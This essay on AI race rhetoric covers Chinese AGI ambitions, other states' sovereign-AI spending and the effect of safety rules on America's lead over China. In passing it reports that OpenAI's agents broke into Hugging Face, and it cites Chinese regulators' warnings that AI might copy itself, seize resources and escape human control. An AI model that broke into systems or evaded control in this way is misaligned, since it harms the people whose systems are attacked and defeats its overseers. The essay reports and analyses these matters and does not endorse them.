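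In September, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere published a road map called "The Last AI Built by Humans". CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes the stages. At first, an AI only carries out improvements that engineers have designed. It then begins to choose how to improve itself, and later decides what new information or experience it needs. At the last stage, it keeps refining the methods by which it improves AI. This is recursive self-improvement in the full sense, the process that is supposed to make a small lead permanent. The researchers gave no timetable, and they wanted developers to test each update for safety before using it.

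The talk is also backed by planned spending. Zhipu said in September that it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising, or up to $3 billion, on its next models and a "fully self-training system". Transformer had earlier compared the roughly $2 billion Zhipu had raised in total with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. The new fundraising makes that comparison out of date, but American companies are still spending far more.

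Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, a view he admits few experts share. But he also said that these companies see themselves as fast followers that can leave the hard problems of safety and security to the Americans and build on the results. Yao Shunyu of Tencent described a similar habit at a January 2026 conference (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*). He said that Chinese teams can usually reproduce a method within months once someone has proved it works, but that too few people in China will bet on an unproven idea.

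A fast follower wants to stay close to the leader without spending what it takes to be first. That isn't quite racing, but such a company might well move ahead if the leader stopped, as opponents of a slowdown fear.

Chinese researchers also have their own ideas about how AGI will arrive. Zhu Songchun, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, both think AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab notes that this view suits a country with many robot makers and few advanced chips. Americans, who have plenty of chips, tend to imagine a sudden explosion of intelligence in software. If AGI has to learn from the physical world, it will probably arrive more gradually, and getting there first will matter less. But Qian warns that because each country expects AGI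 to come from what it already has, neither is well placed to recognise what the other is building.

### The case that Beijing is racing

The best evidence that the Chinese state is racing is its response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find security flaws in software automatically. When Anthropic released it in 2026, Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it, Mint reports. In June Tang promised Elon Musk that China would have a comparable model by the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. In August Tang's company said it had built one.

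In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. Xi has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally. So Chinese leaders talk about a contest too. But Chen was worried that American models could attack China's power grids, banks and other critical systems. A government with that worry would want a model like Mythos for defence even if it thought superintelligence was science fiction.

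If China kept its best models secret, its published plans would be very weak evidence of whether it is racing. Reuters reported in July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. ChinaTalk describes a hypothetical future in which the best Chinese model never leaves the laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours about it.

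Yet a government might hide a model simply because criminals could misuse it. After Mythos, Washington set up what ChinaTalk calls a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" of its own. Xi also emphasized his support for open-source AI in a speech in Shanghai that month, according to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*. A secret project to build superintelligence would need many chips and a lot of electricity, which Katzke and Futerman think would be hard to conceal. Hiding the project would be even harder in a country short of chips, because other companies would notice the missing chips.

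RAND says that Chinese leaders want AI to improve the country's military capabilities as well as its economy, which adds to suspicion that China is racing. But an army can use AI in drones, logistics and intelligence without AGI, so China's military spending on AI isn't evidence of a race to superintelligence, any more than the Pentagon's is.

On balance, the leading Chinese companies are seriously pursuing AGI and the state is competing hard over AI in general, but there is no good public evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence before the United States does. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did "not yet" appear bent on such a race. That still seems right, but the possibility that it will change deserves more weight than it would have a year earlier, because the companies' aims have changed so quickly.

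### Looking for American influence

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's British subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, China's best player, and two months later the State Council issued its AI plan. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". The White House had published a report and a research strategy on AI in October 2016, and the State Council remarked in its plan that the major developed countries were treating AI as a national strategy.

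Foreign examples therefore probably encouraged the plan, but none involved talk of a race to superintelligence. The White House report concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy.

The plan also has older Chinese roots. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) places China's approach to AI in a long history of treating science as a means of development and state-building. It begins with a Beijing subway station, opened in 1984, that has a mural of paper, printing, the compass and gunpowder. With that history, the government might have published an AI plan anyway, and AlphaGo may have affected its date more than its contents.

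In November 2024, the commission advising Congress plainly announced a race by proposing a Manhattan Project for AGI. China's AI+ Initiative, released nine months later, did not address AGI, which suggests that the proposal had not frightened Beijing. Chinese officials may have discounted it because the commission could only give advice. Sheehan told Transformer that AI+ is in line with how the Communist Party had imagined AI six years earlier. American talk of a race grew a great deal in those years, so it seems to have done little to change what Chinese leaders wanted AI for.

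The export controls had a much clearer effect. Beijing's big semiconductor programmes predate the October 2022 controls, but the controls gave it a strong reason to hurry. Xi has pushed for an AI industry that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. According to RAND, the chip shortage forces Chinese companies to choose between building better models now and becoming more resistant to sanctions later. When Washington offered to sell chips again, Beijing told developers not to buy Nvidia's H20 and then let in very few of the better H200s.

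That was an odd thing to do if Beijing believed the race to superintelligence would be over in two or three years. It would then have taken every chip it could get and left supporting Huawei until later. Perhaps Beijing thought its companies could get enough American computing power by smuggling chips or renting computers abroad. The simpler explanation is that it expects a long contest, in which making its own chips matters more than the next model.

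The controls were also an action rather than talk. Talk of a race could still have influenced Beijing indirectly, by leading Washington to impose the controls. Beijing's response to the controls is well documented, but the evidence that talk of a race led Washington to impose them is weaker.

Talk and action are harder to separate in the case of Mythos. Beijing was responding to a real product, but the public couldn't use the model until June, so Chinese officials may at first have had to rely on what Anthropic and others said about it. If so, Anthropic's description of its own model helped speed up Chinese work on a rival. Still, it would have been irresponsible for Anthropic to keep quiet about the security flaws.

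Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, saw the American debate about AI safety in 2026 as a reason for Chinese developers to go faster, although the American warnings were meant to slow AI down. According to Thorbecke, he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the "type of risk" that American companies were discussing. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks".

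Xu was only speculating, and he acknowledged the need for balance. He also runs a company that sells AI chips, so he would gain if Chinese developers hurried. His remark shows how talk could affect Chinese behaviour, but there is no sign that anyone sped up because of it. The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Mint, reported a less dramatic view from engineers at leading Chinese labs, who said that they were months or more behind the Americans and that an existential threat seemed a distant concern.

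### How Beijing answers the warnings

Chinese officials and state media usually treat American calls for a slowdown as a trick. After Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing in September 2026, the state newspaper China Daily called the support it received from other American companies a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared their proposal to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list". A foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering". Xin Qiang, a professor at Fudan University, made the point more calmly, telling the state-run Global Times that countries should not use AI governance to lock in an existing lead (*US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen, 2026).

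The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei had said that democracies should slow down only as far as their lead allowed. It also makes American talk less likely to start a race in the way the simple game predicts, because someone who thinks American executives exaggerate to protect their position may not believe what they say about superintelligence. Unfortunately, the same person won't believe them when they say everyone should slow down.

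Chinese state media can't show what officials think in private, but China's cyberspace regulator seems to take the dangers seriously. In the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, in September 2024, it said it couldn't rule out AI one day obtaining resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with people for control. In the 2025 version, it added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence. It published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, the same day the foreign ministry complained of fearmongering. In that version, the regulator warns that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" and calls for vigilance about whether this could exceed human control.

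Thorbecke thinks version 3.0 was clearly aimed at Western readers, because the regulator also released it in English. But Beijing has also made rules for its own companies. CNA reports that a policy issued in May requires developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and that officials are drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents.

Party publications have begun to discuss the most extreme risks of AI. In January 2026 the party's main newspaper published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (People's Daily, 2026), a conversation with the AI safety researcher Zeng Yi about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. In July the website of Qiushi, the party's theory journal, published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026), about who will take the blame if AI gets out of control. Zhong describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and presents the attack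 as proof that the United States pays too little attention to safety. Zhong also notes that more and more people consider loss of control a real risk, and argues that the answer is to govern AI faster and by no means to refuse to develop it.

Qiushi itself went further in November, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with what people expect and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article doesn't call for a slowdown, and it may reflect the journal's views rather than a change of policy. The Chinese phrase translated as "intelligence explosion", 智能爆发, can also have the looser meaning "intelligence burst".

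The article is good news for anyone who wants China to take seriously the risk of losing control of AI, but it is less reassuring about a race. Someone who believes in an intelligence explosion has reason to fear both the explosion itself and another country having one first. Until recently, Chinese leaders saw AI as something like electricity, which gave them little reason to worry about another country getting there first. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If the government came to believe in superintelligence before it trusted the United States, a real race could begin.

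Chinese writers might have picked up the idea of an intelligence explosion from Americans, who discuss it often, or reached it by watching what AI did in 2026. Zhong's article starts with the attack on Hugging Face, and Chinese companies are also working on self-improvement, so American speeches need not have persuaded anyone in Beijing.

### What would count as proof

To prove that American talk of a race had changed Chinese policy, one would need three kinds of evidence:

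- **A decision that China's older goals don't explain.** More money for chips or factory robots wouldn't qualify. An order to give most of the country's advanced chips to a single superintelligence project would.
- **A record of the reasons.** Internal documents, leaked speeches or later testimony would have to show that the people who made the decision were reacting to American claims about a race.
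- **The right timing.** The decision would have to follow the talk, preferably at a time when Washington hadn't just imposed new controls and no American company had just released a much better model.

A record of the reasons Chinese officials gave would not by itself show that American talk had pushed China to race, because officials also have budgets to defend. A minister might quote Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" to get money for a programme he had wanted for years, just as American companies cite China. The timing could also mislead, since speeches, export controls and new models have tended to arrive close together, making it hard to tell which one China responded to.

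The closest thing to direct testimony comes from Samm Sacks of New America, who was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when Trump released his AI Action Plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant said the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one unnamed person's opinion, reported second-hand, and it concerns an argument inside China rather than a government decision. But it suggests that American talk could do harm without persuading Beijing to race, by making it harder for Chinese advocates of caution to be heard.

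## What other states have done in response

Governments outside the United States and China are also spending heavily on AI, and some of their leaders speak of a race. But these governments mostly worry about depending on American and Chinese technology. They usually respond by pursuing sovereign AI, meaning AI models, chips or data centres under the state's own control.

### Putin's remark

On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian students in a "science lesson" that whoever led in AI would rule the world (Meyer 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). This is an early example of a head of state making something like the dominance claim. But Putin added that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly (AIwire 2017, *Putin*), which a leader who doubted that his own country would come first might well say. A talk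 to students is also weaker evidence of a state response than a funded programme would be.

President François Hollande of France had made a similar claim in March of that year, before Putin, saying that the nations that master AI "will be the powers of tomorrow", according to Ifri's *Artificial Intelligence, The New Chess Piece Of Geopolitics*. The belief that AI will determine which countries are powerful is therefore not purely American. Both men were talking about AI in general, not superintelligence.

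### What five governments have committed

The table lists some of the largest commitments by five governments. The amounts aren't strictly comparable, because they cover different periods and some include money from private investors.

| Government | Commitment | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £2 billion for public computing power and up to £500 million for British AI companies | Growth, security, less dependence on others |
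| European Union | €20 billion for very large data centres | Competing at the frontier, less dependence on others |
| United Arab Emirates | A one-gigawatt data centre, with OpenAI as a partner | An economy less reliant on oil |
| South Korea | 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) requested for 2026 | Growth, a place among the top three AI countries |
| India | ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) over five years from 2024 | Development, technological sovereignty |

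The European Union's plan looks most like an attempt to reach the frontier. According to the AI Now Institute, the European Commission first adapted its supercomputers for training AI, then announced "gigafactories" with 100,000 AI chips each. It wants developers to train models there with hundreds of trillions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron separately announced about €110 billion of investment pledges for France, more than five times the Commission's figure. Investors can still delay or abandon those pledges. The institute says all of this is still small compared with private investment plans in the United States.

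South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, warned parliament when he presented his budget in November 2025 that a country one day late in the age of AI would fall a generation behind. His government had already chosen five teams of Korean companies to build models of their own, so that the country would not have to rely on foreign ones. India's programme is much smaller and pays for shared computing power as well as Indian models.

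The Emirati company G42 is building the data centre in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. It depends on chips that the Trump administration agreed to let the Emirates buy. The Emirates will have a great deal of computing power on their soil but will need continued US approval to expand or replace it.

### Britain

The British government has explained its reasons in unusual detail. It commissioned the entrepreneur Matt Clifford to write the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published in January 2025. In a foreword, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, warned that Britain risked falling behind the United States and China. Clifford mainly wanted economic growth, though he thought having British companies at the frontier might be critical to national security by the end of the decade.

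Clifford called investing in AI an "asymmetric bet". If progress slowed, Britain would still benefit from existing AI, better computers and more skilled people. If progress continued, a country without a stake in advanced AI might see foreigners make all the important decisions about it. This argument doesn't assume that superintelligence is coming or that China is racing.

Clifford wanted Britain to rely partly on private companies and friendly countries. He expected them to provide most of its computing power, with computers owned or allocated by the state making up the smallest part. He also wanted Britain to be the best state partner for companies building frontier AI. A government that expected the first country with superintelligence to dominate all others would hardly be content with this plan.

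Companies influenced the plan's case through the evidence it used, which is less obvious than a warning about China. Clifford wrote that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030, citing a report by the consultancy Public First called "Google's Impact in the UK 2023". He also noted that the industry was investing on a scale that assumed rapid progress, which shows what companies expect, though they might be wrong.

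Ministers later talked more about a race. In January, Liz Kendall said as technology secretary, "We are in a race for the future" (*Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, 2026). In April, she told a defence think tank that rival countries that glimpse a new technology "rush to build it first" (*Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, 2026). She also rejected calls to pause AI, arguing that other nations would exploit the technology to Britain's disadvantage. This repeats the restriction claim, though she didn't name China as the country that would benefit.

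But the policy Kendall announced in April was much less like a race. She defined AI sovereignty for Britain as "reducing over dependencies" and making the country more resilient. Britain would support its own companies and work with other middle powers, such as Canada, Japan and Germany, so that larger countries would need Britain too. Kendall also cited Anthropic's claims about Mythos, but she pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested them, which few politicians can say of the company claims they repeat about China.

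Britain's budget is better evidence of its response than its speeches are. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by techUK, which represents technology companies, puts the AI package of autumn 2026 at more than £700 million. At least £415 million was for security, including defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and £140 million was for sovereign AI and related work. techUK called the £140 million modest by global standards. Even the £500 million originally set aside for British AI companies is less than 1% of the lowest estimate for OpenAI's Stargate project.

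On 2 December 2026, UK ministers announced the first two contracts from a £180 million scheme to buy British AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. Neither has much to do with superintelligence. One went to Arondite, which will help the armed forces run AI on the front line, and the other to a company that aims to make the government's computing cheaper.

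### Dependence on whom?

Britain has reason to worry about its allies as well as its rivals. In June 2026 it banned children under 16 from using social media, and the American embassy warned that the rules would burden American companies. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) describes the dispute and argues that staying close to the United States looks less sensible every day. Daws's *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* (2026) reports that in October the government's science advisers warned that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer".

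The Bennett School's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) asks whether British spending will produce sovereignty or only "managed dependence". Start-ups can use subsidised computers to build products, but they also need customers, and public services tend to buy from large technology companies they already know. The procurement scheme that chose Arondite partly addresses this by making the government an early customer and letting companies keep the intellectual property they create.

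The autumn package shows how hard it is to become independent. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises to cut dependence on other countries, but it also announces that OpenAI and Anthropic will supply a new biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in model credits. That is more than the whole allocation for sovereign AI. The credits won't make Britain less dependent on American AI, though they may well help the laboratory detect dangerous diseases, which matters more than where the models come from.

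The British government has also begun asking for limits on AI. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned Parliament that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027, to agree that people must keep control of AI. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts his position with Trump's aim of winning an AI race against China, and reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart.

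Two days before he spoke, Burnham discussed the risks with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. If they influenced him, they seem to have made him more cautious rather than more eager to race. But the AI Security Institute had also briefed him on the growing risks, so he may have reached the same view without them.

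### Selling sovereignty

According to the AI Now Institute, Nvidia coined the term "sovereign AI". The company used it to mean a country's ability to produce AI with some combination of its own infrastructure, data, workforce and businesses. Nvidia benefits when governments want this, because they need chips for their data centres. Their orders also make Nvidia less dependent on the few cloud companies that buy most of its products and could cut back.

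Nvidia can make this pitch without claiming that superintelligence is near. It is a commercial version of the race argument, aimed at buyers who don't expect to win. A government that owns the building and trains a model in its own language controls its data and how people use the model, but it may still depend on Nvidia for chips, the most important component.

OpenAI's argument relies more on rivalry between political systems. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, which it presented as a way to build on "democratic AI rails" instead of "authoritarian versions of AI" (OpenAI, 2025). Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025).

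OpenAI offered governments several things:

- It would help to build data centres inside the country, so that the country could keep control of its data.
- It would provide a version of ChatGPT adapted to the local language and culture, for uses such as health care and education.
- It would raise a fund for local start-ups, with money from OpenAI and from the country itself.

In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate around the world, and so in what OpenAI called "continued US-led AI leadership". The company planned ten projects for the first phase and said it would coordinate them with the American government. In a separate document on security, OpenAI listed three principles for the programme, including keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. A partner could get better services and more control over its data, but would also be helping to pay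 for the United States to stay ahead in AI.

The programme openly sides with the United States, and nothing suggests that it grew out of the "countries plan" that people at OpenAI reportedly discussed in the company's early years.

Many governments also can't afford OpenAI's programme. *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities* (Schwartz, 2025) raised the question of affordability after an OpenAI executive promoted the programme to Southeast Asian and Gulf countries. The Gulf states can pay for large data centres, but most of their poorer neighbours in Asia can't.

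OpenAI has since offered governments a cheaper option in *Open weights and AI for all*, which proposes open-weight models they can download and run on their own computers. OpenAI still describes this as building on "US-led rails", but it gives a country more independence than a subscription does, since the company can't easily take back a downloaded model. The country would still depend on OpenAI for a better model.

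### Race or insurance

None of the five programmes clearly aims to reach superintelligence first or reserves most of a country's computing power for one or two developers. The EU's gigafactories come closest because of the size of the models they are meant for, but matching the best American models would not mean reaching superintelligence first. South Korea is trying to build strong models of its own, but it hopes to be in the top three, so it isn't planning as if only first place counted.

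The British and Indian programmes look much more like insurance against dependence, combined with ordinary industrial policy. The Emirati data centre is harder to classify, because it adds to the computing power American companies can use even though the Emirates aren't trying to beat the United States. Beijing might reasonably count it on the American side, so, unlike a British start-up fund, it could contribute to a security dilemma.

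*The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, similarly describes middle powers developing AI to avoid being overshadowed by the United States or China. They would have some reason to do so even if nobody talked about superintelligence, since AI is useful and few governments like to rely on foreign suppliers. But talk of a race between the two superpowers probably makes them more anxious, because if both treat AI as a weapon, either might cut off a country that displeased it.

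American companies can then sell protection against a danger that talk of a race has made more believable. What they sell does protect against some dangers, such as a foreign company misusing a country's data, but it protects much less against the US government, which can still block exports of the next generation of chips.

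## Whether restrictions would give China the lead

A safety rule can let China overtake the United States only if it delays American companies by more than their current lead. Simple arithmetic can test whether a rule would do that, although some of the numbers are poor.

### How large the lead is

Most evaluators measure the lead by how many months ago the best American models were as good as the best Chinese models are now. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro model in April. Britain's AI Security Institute studied Chinese open-weight models, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Near the end of the year, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gave a figure that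 covers dozens of tests. Stanford University compares scores instead of dates in its AI Index, and found that the gap has "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026).

| Source | Models compared | China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (from 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
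| NDTV, on the British study | Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese and American models, late 2026 | 6.5 months |
| Business Today, on Stanford's index | Best Chinese and American models, March 2026 | 2.7% |

Stanford's figure is compatible with the others, because a 2.7% difference in scores can take months to close. The previous year's edition relied partly on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Someone asking ordinary questions there may not notice a difference that would matter a lot to a hacker or a scientist.

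The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the choice of test. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but was well behind in cybersecurity, software and abstract reasoning. DeepSeek had described it as roughly level with much newer American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and notes that CAISI reports a widening gap, while an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a steady one.

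A student project, SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), used three measures and found gaps between 1.4% and 6.8%. It also found that developers report scores about five percentage points higher than independent testers do, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. DeepSeek's favorable account of its own model is therefore normal for the industry.

How close China appears to be also depends on the date of the comparison. In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index. By mid-September it was ninth, because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Even in July, Kimi K3 scored only 32.2% in a British and American study of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi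 K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Chinese executives mostly agree that their companies are behind American ones. At a conference in January 2026, Justin Lin of Alibaba said there was a less than 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. But Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought China could catch up in that time.

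A lead of six or seven months is therefore a reasonable working estimate for released models, though companies on both sides may have better unreleased ones. That is much shorter than the year or more that Trump claimed in September, but close to the "six to nine months" given by David Sacks, who concluded that "every month counts".

In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, Graham Webster, a lecturer at Stanford, questions the idea of a single lead. China is already ahead for anyone who wants to run a strong model on their own computers without the developer's permission. But opponents of safety rules usually worry about the most capable models, where the United States is ahead.

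### What safety rules cost

The blogger Scott Alexander estimates the cost of such rules in his 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He leaves out rules about bias or copyright and considers only those about catastrophic risks, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws would make the largest companies publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help attack critical infrastructure or make biological weapons, and tell the government if they could.

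Two non-profit organisations, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests. Alexander guesses that they spend $5 million and $15 million a year, and allows $25 million for a company to do the work itself. He expects GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that the true figure, including staff time and delay, would be about ten times higher, or 1%. He adds another 1% for outside audits and chips that reveal their location, which he expects campaigners to ask for next.

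Alexander then compares this with computing power. He thinks the United States has ten times as much as China. If rules raise the cost of training by 2%, a company that could have trained a model ten times bigger than China's best can still train one about 9.8 times bigger. Chip policy has a far larger effect. He cites a projection by the Institute for Progress that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China if smuggling stopped, and ten times as much if it continued. If Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China, the ratio would fall to about two.

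He also says that a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one or two years. If each further tenfold advantage adds the same lead, losing 2% of their computing power would set American companies back by three to six days. A fall from ten times to twice China's computing power would set them back by eight to 17 months. It is therefore odd to oppose safety tests because of China while supporting chip sales to China, as Sacks has done, unless one thinks the sales would hold back China's own chip industry.

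The estimate has weak points. It rests on two small organisations' budgets and conversations with unnamed employees, and Alexander sides with the people who want the rules. He admits that he could be wrong by a factor of ten and that there might eventually be ten such rules. If each raised costs by 10%, training would cost 2.6 times as much and a tenfold advantage would shrink to less than four. By his conversion, that is a loss of five to ten months, which could use up the whole lead. His conclusion holds for the light rules he describes, but would fail if enough heavier ones were added.

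Alexander's conversion of computing power into lead time is also doubtful. 80,000 Hours says the United States now has about 16 times China's computing power, which by his reckoning should give it a lead of well over a year, but the measured lead is about half that. Chinese companies must be getting more out of their chips than he assumed, or borrowing more from American work.

Alexander thinks that rules for the users of AI could do more damage than rules for its developers. Under Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as he describes it, schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions would have to assess it every year for discrimination. Some might give up on AI. China hopes to make up for weaker models by putting them into more factories, robots and drones, so a rule that discourages adoption could help China more than one that makes OpenAI test its models for biological weapons risks.

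### Weeks of delay against months of lead

Money is also an incomplete measure, because a company can easily afford a test and still have to wait for the result. Suppose the United States is 28 weeks ahead, and a new law requires six weeks of tests before a company releases a model.

If the company's researchers can work on the next model during the tests, every release comes six weeks later than it would have, so the lead in released models falls to 22 weeks and stays there. But if the law also stops the company from starting its next model until the tests are over, the delays add up. With two models a year, the company would lose 12 weeks a year, and the lead would be gone in a little over two years.

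A pause in all frontier work is a different case. The table shows how much of the American lead would remain after each kind of delay. The middle column uses a lead of 17 weeks, the low end of the British estimate. In the last column, China advances at half its usual speed because it has fewer new American ideas and models to learn from.

| Delay | Lead of 28 weeks | Lead of 17 weeks | Lead of 28 weeks, China at half speed |
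|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week test | 22 weeks | 11 weeks | 25 weeks |
| Six-month pause | 2 weeks | China ahead by 9 | 15 weeks |
| One-year pause | China ahead by 24 | China ahead by 35 | 2 weeks |

Nobody knows how much China would slow down if American companies stopped. That matters more than anything else for a long pause, but it hardly matters for a six-week test, because the United States stays ahead in every column of the table. The test might shrink the American lead by even less than the table shows, since Chinese developers who learn from a released American model would also get it six weeks later.

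The claim that restrictions would give China the lead is therefore a strong objection to a year-long pause by the United States alone, but a weak one to a testing duty. Few people are asking for such a pause. Even Pause AI, which Alexander considers the most extreme group of its kind, mainly wants a treaty that China would also sign.

### Mutually Assured Deregulation

In "Mutually Assured Deregulation", Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that dropping safety rules to gain speed would be a mistake even for a country that cared only about its own security. For the trade to make sense, he says, a lead must last, rules must slow companies down enough to matter, and being first must make the country safer by more than dropping the rules makes it vulnerable. He thinks none of these conditions holds.

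Abiri points out that American companies attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024 and Chinese ones $9.3 billion. Yet the gap between the two countries' best models on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, shrank that year from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. MMLU exaggerates the change, since a test can't show much of a gap once the best models on both sides get most of it right. More recent measurements of the gap in months suggest that China soon matches each American advance, but that the Americans have usually made another by then. A country can stay ahead for years this way, so the lead is more durable than Abiri suggests.

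His evidence that good rules can speed up innovation comes mostly from outside AI. British financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision got them approved 40% faster than usual and attracted more investment. American drug reviews, which used to take a median of 26.6 months, now take about ten. But the British firms may have been better than average to begin with, and the drug figures compare a slow regulator with a faster one, not with no regulator. These examples show that the design of a rule matters and that a regulator with enough staff and fixed deadlines needn't hold anyone up for long, but not that safety tests would make AI companies faster.

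Abiri is most persuasive about security. Without checks on orders for synthetic DNA or tests of what a model knows about pathogens, an American model could help a small group make a biological weapon and use it in America. Without rules on labelling AI-generated material, foreign propagandists have an easier job. In the longer run, companies that rush may build systems they can't control. A lead over China doesn't protect people from these dangers, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an American company. If Beijing relaxes its rules for the same reason, both countries end up more exposed and neither gains an advantage. Abiri's title refers to this outcome.

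But he concedes the trade could be rational if even a year of superiority were decisive. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months might be enough. Abiri's evidence about how quickly rivals catch up doesn't refute him, because none of it comes from a period when AI was improving itself.

Someone who expects such a period could also reply that small delays compound. OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all say their models already speed up their research, so a company that gets a better model later will also start using it to build the next one later.

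Suppose an American company would reach self-improving AI in two years, and a rule makes all its work take 2% longer. The company would arrive about two weeks late, and a 28-week lead would shrink to 26. The delay is the same even if progress accelerates throughout, because if every step takes 2% longer, so does the whole process. But each week matters more as progress accelerates. In an intelligence explosion, two weeks could separate a useful research assistant from a system far beyond human ability.

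Those two weeks could decide the race if China were only a week behind. If China is six months behind, acceleration also magnifies the 26 weeks of lead that remain. The reply is therefore a good reason to worry about small delays in a very close race, and about rules that would hold American companies back for months during the explosion, but a poor reason to oppose a light testing duty now.

### China's own rules

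Chinese regulators have also delayed their country's AI companies. Under China's 2023 rules for generative AI, Baidu, for example, held back its ERNIE Bot chatbot for about six months while regulators completed a security assessment, according to Abiri. Yet when Sacks later defended the repeal of Biden's executive order, he said that China would "obviously not" do to its own companies what the order had done to American ones.

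Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk that the approvals were essentially licences at first but have since become more like registration. By March 2025 the authorities had registered 346 generative AI services, and Abiri says that most leading models were approved in weeks once companies knew what paperwork to prepare. Sheehan still calls the system burdensome because companies must run a battery of tests and submit the results, which takes many hours of staff time.

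Most of that time is spent on politics and other sensitive content. A Chinese company has to show that its chatbot won't embarrass the Communist Party, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act are meant to prevent catastrophes. Sacks could therefore say that China had not adopted the kind of safety rule he was objecting to. But in a race, an engineer who spends a month on censorship tests loses as much time as one who spends it on tests for biological weapons.

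The burdens of the two countries' rules are hard to compare because Sheehan discusses staff hours and Alexander discusses a share of training costs. The 2023 delays were longer than the six weeks in the example above. China's present rules also seem heavier than the laws Alexander describes, which require companies to test and report but not to register each service with a censor.

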